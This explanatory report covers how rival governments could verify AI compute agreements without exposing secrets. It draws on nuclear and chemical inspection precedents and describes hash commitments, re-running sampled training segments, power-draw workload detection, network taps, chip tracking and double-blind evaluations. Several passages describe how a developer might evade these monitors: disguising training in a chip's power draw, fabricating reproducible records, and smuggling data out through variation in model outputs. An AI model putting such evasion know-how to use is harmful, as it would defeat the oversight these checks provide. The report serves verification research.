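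The IAEA normally shares its detailed report only with member states and gives the public a short statement and a summary, as the Carnegie Endowment (2013) explained when the full report for 2012 leaked. The public conclusions can still be informative. For 2024, the IAEA announced that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had accepted its fullest set of inspection powers. For another 61, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared. The public can read these conclusions and see their limits, but has to trust the IAEA about the evidence.

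Iran's case shows that a state may refuse inspections when it no longer believes its information is safe. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again in February 2026. According to the Associated Press story *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Boston 25 News), Iran has since refused to discuss the return of inspectors while it is under threat of attack. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and said the UN agency's information must not be "disclosed, misused or exploited".

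The IAEA had offered to take Iran's security concerns into account when arranging access (IAEA, 2026). But according to a later report (IAEA, 2026), it also warned that without declarations and access, it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Inspectors have been unable to verify a uranium stockpile that could supply up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. As with Iraq, outsiders cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the government is protecting itself or hiding a weapons programme.

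### Limiting what inspectors see in factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, had to cover private chemical plants as well as arsenals. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory, and the inspected state cannot refuse it. But it can use managed access, which means negotiating what the inspectors see once they arrive. It may remove confidential papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let the inspectors choose a sample of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. It may also restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present, so that a sample does not reveal a commercial recipe. If the state withholds something, it has to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it withheld does not violate the treaty.

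The inspectors work for an international organisation, and the convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* has separate rules for protecting sensitive installations during their visits. Their final report on a challenge inspection goes to all the member governments, including the one that requested the inspection, but not automatically to the public. It is uncertain how well this would work in a real dispute, because no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Managed access has been used much more in routine visits to declared plants, where less is at stake.

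Governments tried to give the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned germ weapons since 1975, a similar system. They negotiated a verification protocol from 1995 until July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said it would put national security and confidential business information at risk and would do little to catch cheats. These objections correspond to Coe and Vaynman's two conditions, and by Mahley's account the draft failed both.

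Commercial secrecy was only one of the objections. Daley also mentions disputes over biodefence and export controls, but thinks the nature of the technology made the politics harder. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain many valuable processes unrelated to weapons. The convention still has no standing inspectorate.

### Letting a machine see the evidence

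Nuclear warheads show the problem most clearly, because a good measurement of a warhead can reveal how to design one. Weapons scientists responded by developing the information barrier, a sealed case containing a detector and a simple computer. The detector measures the warhead's radiation, and the computer compares the measurements with agreed thresholds and shows the inspector a green or red light, without revealing the measurements to anyone.

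The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment of this kind between 1996 and 2002, for tasks such as confirming that a closed container held more than an agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium. They never put it into regular use. Each side also has to trust the box, because the inspector may suspect that the owner has rigged the light, and the owner may suspect a hidden transmitter.

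In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in *Nature* a way to avoid recording the secret. They borrowed an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their method compares a warhead under test with a reference warhead that the inspector believes is real, perhaps because the inspector picked it at random from a deployed missile.

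A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead and leaves a shadow picture on a bank of detectors. Before the test, the owner secretly loads the detectors with the negative of the picture a real warhead would make. If the warhead is genuine, the two add up to a uniform blank, so the inspector has no picture to study.

An owner could try to pass off a fake by loading a bank of detectors with a negative made to match it. To prevent this, the inspector randomly chooses which bank goes behind which warhead. A doctored bank then has a 50% chance of ending up behind the reference warhead, where the mismatch would show. A cheat would go undetected through five rounds only about 3% of the time.

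Researchers have since tested the principle on metal cubes. Even if it works perfectly on warheads, it can show only that two objects match, not that a country has no other warheads hidden elsewhere.

### Why AI is a harder case

Each of these arrangements depends on some feature of the weapons that AI lacks. Uranium is heavy and scarce, and a country that learned a rival's warhead design would still need the material and the factories. But a thief can copy an AI model in moments and run it on chips they already own, and an inspector may remember a training method. If rivals learn that method, the company cannot undo the leak, whereas Saddam could have moved to another palace after an inspection.

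Private firms own most of these secrets, but governments would sign the treaty. There are precedents for handling this. For example, when American nuclear companies ask for special treatment of sensitive information, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is supposed to weigh their competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate with the IAEA. Most of those companies, though, risk only ordinary commercial secrets. An AI company's training methods are commercially valuable and might also decide which state leads in military power, so both the company and its government could object to an inspection.

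The third difficulty is that permitted and forbidden work use the same chips. A chemical inspector can test for a listed nerve agent and ignore everything else, but a forbidden training run uses the same kinds of arithmetic as a permitted one. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. To check compliance, monitors might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the workload. They could then learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, which data centres do national-security work, and how a leading company organises its training.

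Even very limited reports could reveal more than intended. A series of statements saying only that a company had stayed under the limit might show how often it runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite pictures and hiring data. Better AI would make such inferences easier, and a rival could store reports now and analyse them with later systems. Daley therefore expects a vicious circle in which states disclose less because they fear spying, their rivals demand more because they still have doubts, and the new demands increase the fear of spying.

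The timing of inspections also matters more for AI than for nuclear material. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, but an inspector who discovers a forbidden training run a month late may find that the model is finished and has already been copied elsewhere.

Daley proposes what he calls filterability, which means that monitoring equipment should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. This is essentially an information barrier for data centres. Researchers have reduced leakage in a few small verification tasks, but Daley considers it conjecture that any such system would hold up against a hostile state.

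## How can the use of AI chips be checked without exposing what runs on them?

Confidential schemes for checking AI chips have a machine, instead of an inspector, read the developer's code and report only whether the developer kept the rules. An information barrier similarly limits what a warhead inspection reveals. Checking chips is harder because a data centre may run thousands of different jobs in a month and leave no physical trace of them, whereas a warhead stays the same while a detector measures it.

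Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into four claims for a verifier to check:

1. The work that the developer declares is the work its chips did.
2. The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require, such as passing a safety test.
3. The known data centres did no large piece of work that the developer left out of its declarations.
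4. Nobody is running a large hidden data centre, or a large number of chips scattered over many sites.

If all four claims are true, nobody can have broken the rules on a large scale (thousands of high-end AI chips used for several months). Smaller violations could go undetected, and catching them would mean intruding on a lot more ordinary computing. A cheat would fake whichever claim is easiest, so a scheme is only about as reliable as its weakest check. For example, perfect records of one training run are little use if the developer has a secret second data centre.

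### Committing to the work and re-running samples

A verifier can use a cryptographic hash to hold a developer to a declaration without reading it. A hash is a short string that a public formula computes from a file of any size. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from its hash or to make another file with the same hash. A developer can therefore give a rival government the hash of its training code without revealing the code, and cannot later present different code as the original.

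Checking a training run would go as follows:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights at that moment. It keeps the checkpoints, the code and the training data, and sends the verifier only their hashes.
2. Afterwards, the verifier chooses some segments of the run at random. A segment is the work between one checkpoint and the next.
3. The developer loads the files for those segments into a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have secured.
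4. The cluster computes the files' hashes and compares them with the ones the developer sent earlier.
5. It repeats the training from the first checkpoint of each segment and compares the result with the second checkpoint.
6. It gives the verifier a pass or a fail, and nothing else leaves.

The hashes have to arrive before the verifier chooses the segments, because a developer that knew the choice would need honest records for those segments only. The same method works for a model in use, with the cluster re-running a random sample of users' requests and comparing the answers.

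In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies, guards and operates the cluster's computers, so it knows the computers ran the test properly. The developer guards the room around them. It watches the operators, checks that nobody leaves with a storage device, and limits how much data can get out, if necessary by shielding the room against radio signals.

The cluster can be small because the verifier only needs to check a small random sample of segments. Suppose the developer has falsely declared 1% of the segments and the verifier samples 300. Each sampled segment has a 99% chance of having been declared truthfully, so the chance that all 300 were is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The verifier therefore has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment. The total number of segments hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than 300.

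This calculation assumes that the developer cannot predict or influence which segments are chosen, and that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If re-running exposed only half of the false segments, the chance of catching one would fall to 78%. The chance also falls when less of the work is falsely declared. At 0.1%, 300 samples would catch it only 26% of the time. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that a verifier would then need 3,200 samples to reach 96%. If a developer could get what it wanted by falsifying a few segments out of a million, sampling would almost certainly miss them. Baker and colleagues would therefore add tests that take little computation and cover every segment.

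Checking more samples need not take much computing. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that re-running 3,200 samples of models' answers would take about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used in a day at the scale of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models. About three server processors could do this, or about 275 on pessimistic assumptions, with longer texts and ten times as many samples.

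Honest work may also fail to reproduce exactly. Chips round numbers as they calculate, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If one honest segment in a thousand failed for this reason, 300 checks would raise at least one false alarm 26% of the time. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for customers who pay a company to adapt its proprietary model. To reduce false alarms, the system accepts small differences between the recorded and recomputed values, but this also lets a cheat alter values slightly without being caught.

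Developers can increasingly remove the differences altogether when a model is answering questions rather than being trained. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that makes a large commercial model's answers exactly reproducible, apparently with little loss of speed.

A developer could still fabricate a record that reproduces perfectly, to hide what its chips really did. Baker and colleagues list further tests that would make this harder. For example, the verifier could require a model to start from random weights and go through its training data in a random order, which leaves the developer less room to arrange a convenient result. They concede that these tests are rules of thumb that someone might find a way around. Random ordering also doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which is common in reinforcement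 learning, where a model learns by trial and error.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers an alternative to recomputing whole answers. The developer commits to every intermediate value the network computed to produce an answer, and the verifier asks for some of these values and checks whether they are consistent. But the method treats the network's architecture as public, and the architecture can be one of the secrets a developer most wants to keep.

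### Testing the declared models

Once the verifier has the hash of a model's weights, the trusted cluster can also test the model without revealing the weights to the verifier or the test questions to the developer. The developer loads the weights, the cluster confirms that their hash matches the one in the training records, and the verifier loads the questions. Without the hash check, a developer could submit a weaker or better-behaved model than the one it uses.

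Somebody still has to decide what the cluster should check for. A fixed program leaks the least, but its programmers have to foresee everything a developer might do. Human auditors can follow up on odd results, but they learn secrets by doing so. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might eventually follow up instead, like the "AI inspector" in IFP's proposal.

The cluster also cannot make up for a poor test. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the science of testing AI models was still at an early stage, and that governments might therefore be unable to verify many important properties even with secure hardware.

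### Six sources of evidence

Re-running can confirm the work on a developer's list, but it can't show that the list is complete. To check that, the verifier needs evidence from the data centre or the people who work there. Baker and colleagues sort the possible sources into six layers. Each could in principle support all four claims by itself, and using several would guard against one failing.

| Layer | What it collects | What leaves, and who receives it |
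|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the code, data and weights that each chip used | The verifier receives certificates or test results |
| Network taps | Data that chips exchange with each other or with the outside world | The verifier receives hashes or test results, and a trusted cluster receives samples of the data |
| Analog sensors | Power use, electric current, heat or electromagnetic signals | The verifier receives readings or an analysis of them, plus a pass or fail from re-running |
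| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know and choose to report | The verifier receives a narrow description of a violation |
| Interviews | Employees' answers to questions both sides have agreed | The verifier receives the answers |
| National intelligence | Whatever a government's agencies can find out | That government, which may share little of it |

The first three layers protect secrets only if both sides trust the equipment, so Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet the designs and take apart a random sample of the devices. The other three layers need much less equipment, but they rely on people to disclose only what was agreed.

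### Accounting for the chips' time

Compute accounting is a way to find missing work by arithmetic. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second, and they run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, meaning that they do 40% of the operations they could do at full speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the chips do

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

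If the company's declared runs add up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations, then 0.6 × 10^25, or about a fifth of the total, is unexplained. The absolute size of the gap matters as well as the percentage. An American executive order temporarily required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute*. The gap here is about a sixteenth of that threshold, but at a company with 100,000 chips, an unexplained fifth would be more than half the threshold.

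The calculation assumes that the verifier has counted every chip, all of them ran throughout, and the manufacturer's figure for their top speed is right. It also assumes that both totals count the same kind of operation. Chips run faster with less precise numbers. Developers also sometimes repeat calculations to save memory, so a chip may do more operations than the declared model needs.

Utilisation is the least certain figure. If it was 32%, the declared runs would account for all the work, but if it was 50%, more than a third of the work would be unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. They suggest that the verifier assume a high figure, so that a cheat can't hide work by using its chips unusually efficiently. An honest company with inefficient software would then appear to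 be hiding work. The verifier could offer technical help, but that would make a rival's chips more productive.

Electricity use is an unreliable measure of how much work the chips did, because the energy needed for one operation varies with the precision of the numbers, the data and the speed of the chip, all of which the operator controls. If the declared work could have used anywhere from 80 to 100 units of energy, a reading of 100 could mean that it used all 100, or that it used 80 and hidden work used the other 20.

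Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden computing this uncertainty allows and measured the relevant quantities on NVIDIA's A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chips' full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format. The worst case assumes that every uncertain quantity has the value most helpful to a cheater, which may be impossible in practice. However, a schedule designed to match the expected energy use still hid work equal to at least 0.41 times that capacity.

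The A100 figure is much lower, at 0.059, if the verifier can, among other things, re-run the declared work under the conditions it observed. If that figure applied to the example company's chips, which could have done about 7.8 × 10^25 operations at full speed, they could still have done 4.6 × 10^24 hidden operations, or three quarters of the unexplained fifth. Kimpson and colleagues also assume that the declared work really ran, which a meter cannot confirm, so a verifier that used power readings would still need a trusted cluster.

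The pattern of a chip's electricity use may be more informative about its workload than the total. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training, answering questions and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not encountered. Training is recognisable mainly because the chip draws current differently when it updates the model's weights. Gargiulo and Kulp used an external probe because the chip's own readings pass through software that the operator controls, and a dishonest operator could invent readings or replay old ones.

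The researchers then tried to disguise training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested each disguise against a detector trained on the other three. The detector caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but caught the hardest only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule raised this to at least 98%.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded what permitted work looks like in a GPU's supply current and used software to flag anything else. In tests on one H200, the software flagged at least 99.9% of the periods that contained prohibited training, though it had never been given an example of training. It also found all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

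One alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, but at the rate it implies, 10,000 chips with a probe each would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day. The method also depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. An incomplete recording usually causes constant alarms, which alert the verifier to a problem, but a recording contaminated by training can make the monitor miss later training while appearing to work normally. Kimpson used a very small model and did not test the method against an operator who adapts its disguise to the detector.

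### Watching the network and the chips themselves

Network taps provide digital records rather than the physical traces that sensors pick up. Cankaya and colleagues designed a tap for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It hashes the data entering and leaving and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The verifier can later choose any of the hashes and require the developer to load the original data into a trusted cluster.

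Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplies. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the developer a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the developer can confirm that only hashes are leaving. The device sends data out on a fixed schedule and fills spare fields with random numbers that both sides helped to generate, because either side could otherwise use the timing or those fields to send out hidden messages.

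This would make it hard for a developer to get the results of secret work out of the building, but would not prevent the work itself. It also works only if the results have no other way out. The largest remaining gap is that AI models' answers are slightly unpredictable, so a developer could hide information in the variation. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could send out about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to transfer a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the answers exactly reproducible would remove most of that capacity.

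Taps on the links between chips in a data centre would give more direct evidence of what the chips were running. But the data flows so fast that a single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive within ten seconds, and Baker and colleagues say that the most useful links use proprietary technology that would need redesigning. No one had worked out how to tell from the intercepted data whether a cluster ran only the declared program.

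Security features in the chips offer the most complete view of how they are used. With secure boot, a chip starts only with approved basic software, which could record every job. With confidential computing, the chip runs a program while hiding the data from the machine's operator, then signs a certificate that shows which program it ran. Companies already sell services that use confidential computing. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) mentions a Microsoft service that publishes which model and software versions its protected machines may run, and a similar approach from Anthropic.

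Those services mainly protect customers from a cloud company or from outsiders. Under a treaty, the chips would have to resist a government that owns them, can take them apart, and may be working with their designer. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Engineers often cannot fix hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million NVIDIA H100 chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

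*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that confidential computing on AI chips needs more research and development before governments can use it for verification. It cites an earlier finding that the technology could not yet protect work spread over several chips, which includes any large training run, although NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation of chips would provide this protection.

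### Employees and hidden data centres

Large projects are hard to keep secret from the people who work on them. Baker and colleagues counted the named contributors to three models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. In a whistleblower programme, employees could look at some of their employer's confidential declarations and tell the verifier if anything was wrong. The company might have to send many employees on regular visits to an office secured by the verifier, so that the company could not tell who had reported something. Both sides would agree in advance what employees may disclose. For example, employees might be allowed to describe a violation but not to share code or weights.

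Interviews can reach people who have not come forward, but they work only if accomplices are bad at lying. Intelligence agencies can operate without the other side's permission, but third countries would have difficulty checking their findings.

A government could also involve only a few loyal people in a violation and watch them closely. This becomes easier as AI does more of the engineering, though people would still have to build and maintain the secret project's data centre.

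All the sensors and taps would be in data centres the verifier knows about. To find hidden ones, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips instead of searching for buildings, because developers can spread training over many sites while only a few companies can make the chips. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. The time a new chip's signals take to reach servers around the world could also show roughly where it is, unless someone has extracted the secret key that identifies the chip.

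The location of AI chips is less sensitive than what runs on them. Knowing where data centres are might help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The harder problem is finding chips sold before anybody was tracking them.

### How much of this exists?

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues combine the technical parts into two complete schemes. The goal of both, which they call verifiable confidential computing, is for a developer to prove that all its computing followed the rules without revealing anything else. In both schemes, the rival governments would together build and secure a neutral data centre to serve as the trusted cluster. One scheme gets the hashes from confidential computing in the AI chips, and the other gets them from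 new hardware in the network.

The chip-based scheme could start sooner, because some leading chips already have the necessary features. But nobody can inspect an entire advanced chip without destroying it, so each government would have to trust that the other's chips contain no hidden functions. Network hardware can be simpler, and rivals could inspect it or make it together in an older type of factory. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months, but they say the cost and difficulty of a full network-based scheme are unknown. They suggest running both schemes at once, since a flaw in one might not affect the other.

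According to one assessment, governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. It rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small sites and that the rules cover even military and intelligence work.

Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful about the technology but more hopeful about starting soon. They think verification of many agreements is probably feasible even at short notice, because access, such as in-person inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technology. But they wrote in November 2024 that most of the mechanisms they examined needed years of research, and they called the mutually trusted computers needed for re-running "a tall order". In one of their more optimistic estimates, a team could design and test one version of a secure processor in less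 than two years. Engineers could attach it to existing AI chips to compare the chips' memory with the declared work.

Two years later, the parts are at very different stages:

| Part | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cryptographic hashes | In everyday use |
| Physical inspections and whistleblower programmes | Available now, with precedents in other fields |
| Confidential computing | On sale, but not dependable against a hostile government |
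| Exact re-running of a model's answers | Possible with some current models |
| Identifying work from electric current | Laboratory tests on single chips |
| Hashing all traffic in and out of a data centre | A detailed design, with no working device |
| Monitoring inside AI chips that resists tampering | Does not yet exist, according to Kimpson and colleagues |
| A neutral data centre that rival governments both trust | A proposal |

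Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration of their network device, one of the missing parts, in a few months. It would need only the device, one AI server and a second server for checking. The demonstration would test the design but would not show that it could withstand attacks by a government's best engineers. The researchers call for specialists in cybersecurity and physical security to attack the device.

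Treaty proposals already include some of these methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require operators to declare what their chips are doing and a treaty body to coordinate the re-running of that work. But *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for controlling AI internationally, lists re-running in only three and on-site inspectors in seven.

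## Must the verification tools themselves be open to inspection?

Rival governments would be as wary of monitoring equipment in data centres as of the sealed boxes built for warhead inspections. Neither side can simply trust the manufacturer, which may answer to the other government. Both can rely on the equipment only if both can examine how it works. Examining it need not reveal the models, code and data that it checks.

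### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in an essay on military ciphers that a cipher system should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key overnight, but it may need years to replace a cipher machine that thousands of soldiers use, and the enemy will probably capture one eventually.

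Checking a training run by re-running random samples fits the principle well. The developer can know the hash formula, the number of samples and the comparison software, as long as it doesn't know in advance which segments the verifier will choose. That choice works like a key, which the verifier can easily change for every inspection.

Software that detects training from a chip's electric current is less suited to open inspection. A developer with a copy could try out disguises in private until one worked. But if the verifier kept the software secret, the developer could not tell what else it was recording. By Kerckhoffs's standard, the verifier should assume that the developer has studied the software, and should rely on it only to the extent that it would still work against such a developer.

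The principle does not require anyone to publish a design, and an army with a strong cipher may still keep it secret as an extra obstacle. Verification equipment needs to be open to inspection because each side fears that the other has hidden a function in it. Only the two sides strictly need to see the design. Publishing it would let outside experts look for flaws that both governments had missed, and would let third countries judge whether to trust the equipment. But it would also help anyone who wanted to exploit a flaw before the governments fixed it.

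### Hardware that both sides can examine

Baker and colleagues call for open-source designs for the parts of an AI chip that would support verification, such as secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection. Experts would vet the designs before chip makers built them into leading chips. The rest of the chip could stay secret, which would make the idea easier for a company like NVIDIA to accept. However, a hidden function in the secret part might be able to bypass the open part.

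Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would avoid some of this difficulty by putting the checking in a separate device. A small processor vetted by both sides would sit next to the AI chip, monitor the data going in and out, and check that the chip was following agreed rules. The guarantees are flexible because the parties could load new rules later without replacing the hardware. But a party that could load rules on its own could also load spyware, so both sides would have to sign each update. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement by devices that can also enforce rules, for example by slowing or stopping a chip.

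Reading a chip's published design does not show that the factory followed it. The design is a kind of computer code, which software turns into a layout of transistors and wires for the factory to print. To check a finished chip, engineers would strip it layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, reconstruct the circuits and compare them with the code. Baker and colleagues list that comparison as an unsolved research problem. A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and a saboteur might alter the impurities in the silicon to change how some of them behave without changing their shape in the photographs.

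The examination also destroys the chip, so nobody has examined the chips in use. This matters less if the hidden function is part of the design, because every chip would have it and a thorough study of one would be enough. If the factory altered only some of the chips, inspectors would have to sample. As with re-run training segments, a sample of 300 would probably include an altered chip if 1% were altered. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $9 million, which governments could afford, but examining 300 advanced chips would take an enormous amount of work. If a saboteur needed only one altered chip among 10,000, a sample of 300 would have a 3% chance of including it.

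This is a further reason to prefer simple devices from older factories, which have fewer and larger circuits to compare.

### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20 chips

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a less powerful AI chip that the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translated the regulator's statement. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features, and that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It told NVIDIA to explain the risk of backdoors, meaning hidden ways into the chips, and to submit supporting material, but gave no technical evidence that the H20 had a backdoor.

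The lawmakers' proposal was the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress that May. It would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, so that the United States could catch smugglers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the popular method, which times a chip's signed replies to servers at known places. If the round trip through optical fibre takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away.

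This method satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle because only the key that identifies the chip has to stay secret. A smuggler who knows how the method works still cannot make a signal travel faster than light, so the United States could publish the whole design without weakening it.

NVIDIA denied the allegation the same day. Its longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argued that its chips had no such features and should never have them, because a control built for one government is also a target for hackers. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and its existence undermined users' trust. NVIDIA did not object to monitoring software that customers choose to install.

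The company had a commercial interest in this position because it wanted to sell chips in both countries. Its denial may well have been true, but Chinese engineers had no practical way to confirm it. The Chinese government also had its own interests. Ten days before the summons, its Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese ones. The summons is therefore weak evidence of how China would react to a device that its own experts had helped to design.

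Since then, tracking has become more common and less voluntary. In December 2025 NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that helps data centres manage their chips and can estimate where they are. Tom's Hardware reported that it can't switch a chip off. Converge Digest noted that NVIDIA had open-sourced the part that runs on customers' machines so that customers could check what it collects. At first, Fleet Intelligence did not share locations with NVIDIA or the American government by default, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube del sudeste* (2026).

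In early November 2026 NVIDIA made the software compulsory for its official cloud partners in Southeast Asia. On 30 November it extended the requirement to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that NVIDIA would be able to verify the identity and location of chips during inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. A customer who read all the open-source code in 2025 could not have learned from it that this would happen.

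The Chip Security Act also advanced in March 2026, when a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The semiconductor industry's association called the act's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, later said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that they could comply, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reported. Foster added that they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment. If Foster is right, the industry's public statements alone would have given customers a poor idea of what the chips could do.

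Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, though Congress had yet to pass it. The bill would require chip makers to track advanced chips and tell the government if they suspected that prohibited users had them. The Senate version also provides for a study of further features, including ways to verify what a chip is running. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* notes that the study's report could have a classified annex. If the annex contained the details of a required feature, foreign buyers would again have to guess what was in their chips.

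Location checks would not let the United States disable a chip. But Foster plans a bill next year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. That would come close to the remote control that the Chinese regulator said in 2025 it feared.

China objected on two grounds. The first was that the H20 might contain a hidden feature. Publishing the design and letting Chinese experts check the chips could in principle have resolved that concern. The second was that the features Congress wanted would serve only the United States, which publication would not change. A treaty would require one device that reports the same things about American and Chinese data centres and that neither government can change alone. Few Chinese buyers are now directly affected, because NVIDIA has stopped selling them the H200, the most advanced chip it could license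 for China, but any American-made monitoring device would meet the same suspicion.

### Testing a model that the tester cannot see

Companies and evaluators face a smaller version of this problem. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outsiders can test proprietary AI properly only if the company's model weights and the evaluator's test questions both stay secret.

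In 2024 OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic tried out a way to protect both. They used a secure enclave, a form of confidential computing. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

1. Each side supplied a mock version of its model or questions, with the right format but invented contents.
2. A researcher used the mock versions to write the test code, and attached rules about who would receive the results.
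3. AISI and Anthropic each read the code and approved it.
4. The real model and questions travelled in encrypted form to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, which ran the test.
5. The enclave sent the results to the researcher and then shut down, erasing what was left.

Both organisations saw the test code and the model's architecture. Only the researcher who started the test received the results. The process took 28 minutes on a joint call. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the code.

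The 2024 trial involved no real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for AISI's confidential questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says the trial therefore missed the most important milestone, which was for two organisations to protect their actual confidential material.

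Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026 that it had now done so with two outside evaluators: AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

| | 2024 trial | 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models |
| Questions | Five rows from a biology dataset | Unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons and from the Singapore institute |
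| Cloud provider | Microsoft | Google |
| Who could read the test code and the code that ran the model | Both sides | Both sides, except for some of Google's code |
| Who saw the results | The researcher who started the test | The evaluators |

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains how evaluators can know what an enclave will do with their questions. The enclave hashes each layer of its software as it loads, and the chip signs the hashes with a key that only a genuine chip has. The hashes are of little use unless evaluators know which software produced them. Engineers should therefore publish the source code and make the builds reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file and hash. A single honest outsider can then expose a substitution by compiling the code and getting a different hash.

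Under the paper's proposal, each side could still black out parts of its program, as long as software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. Most of the code that runs a neural network consists of ordinary mathematical operations, so without learning how the model worked, an evaluator could be confident that the hidden parts leaked nothing.

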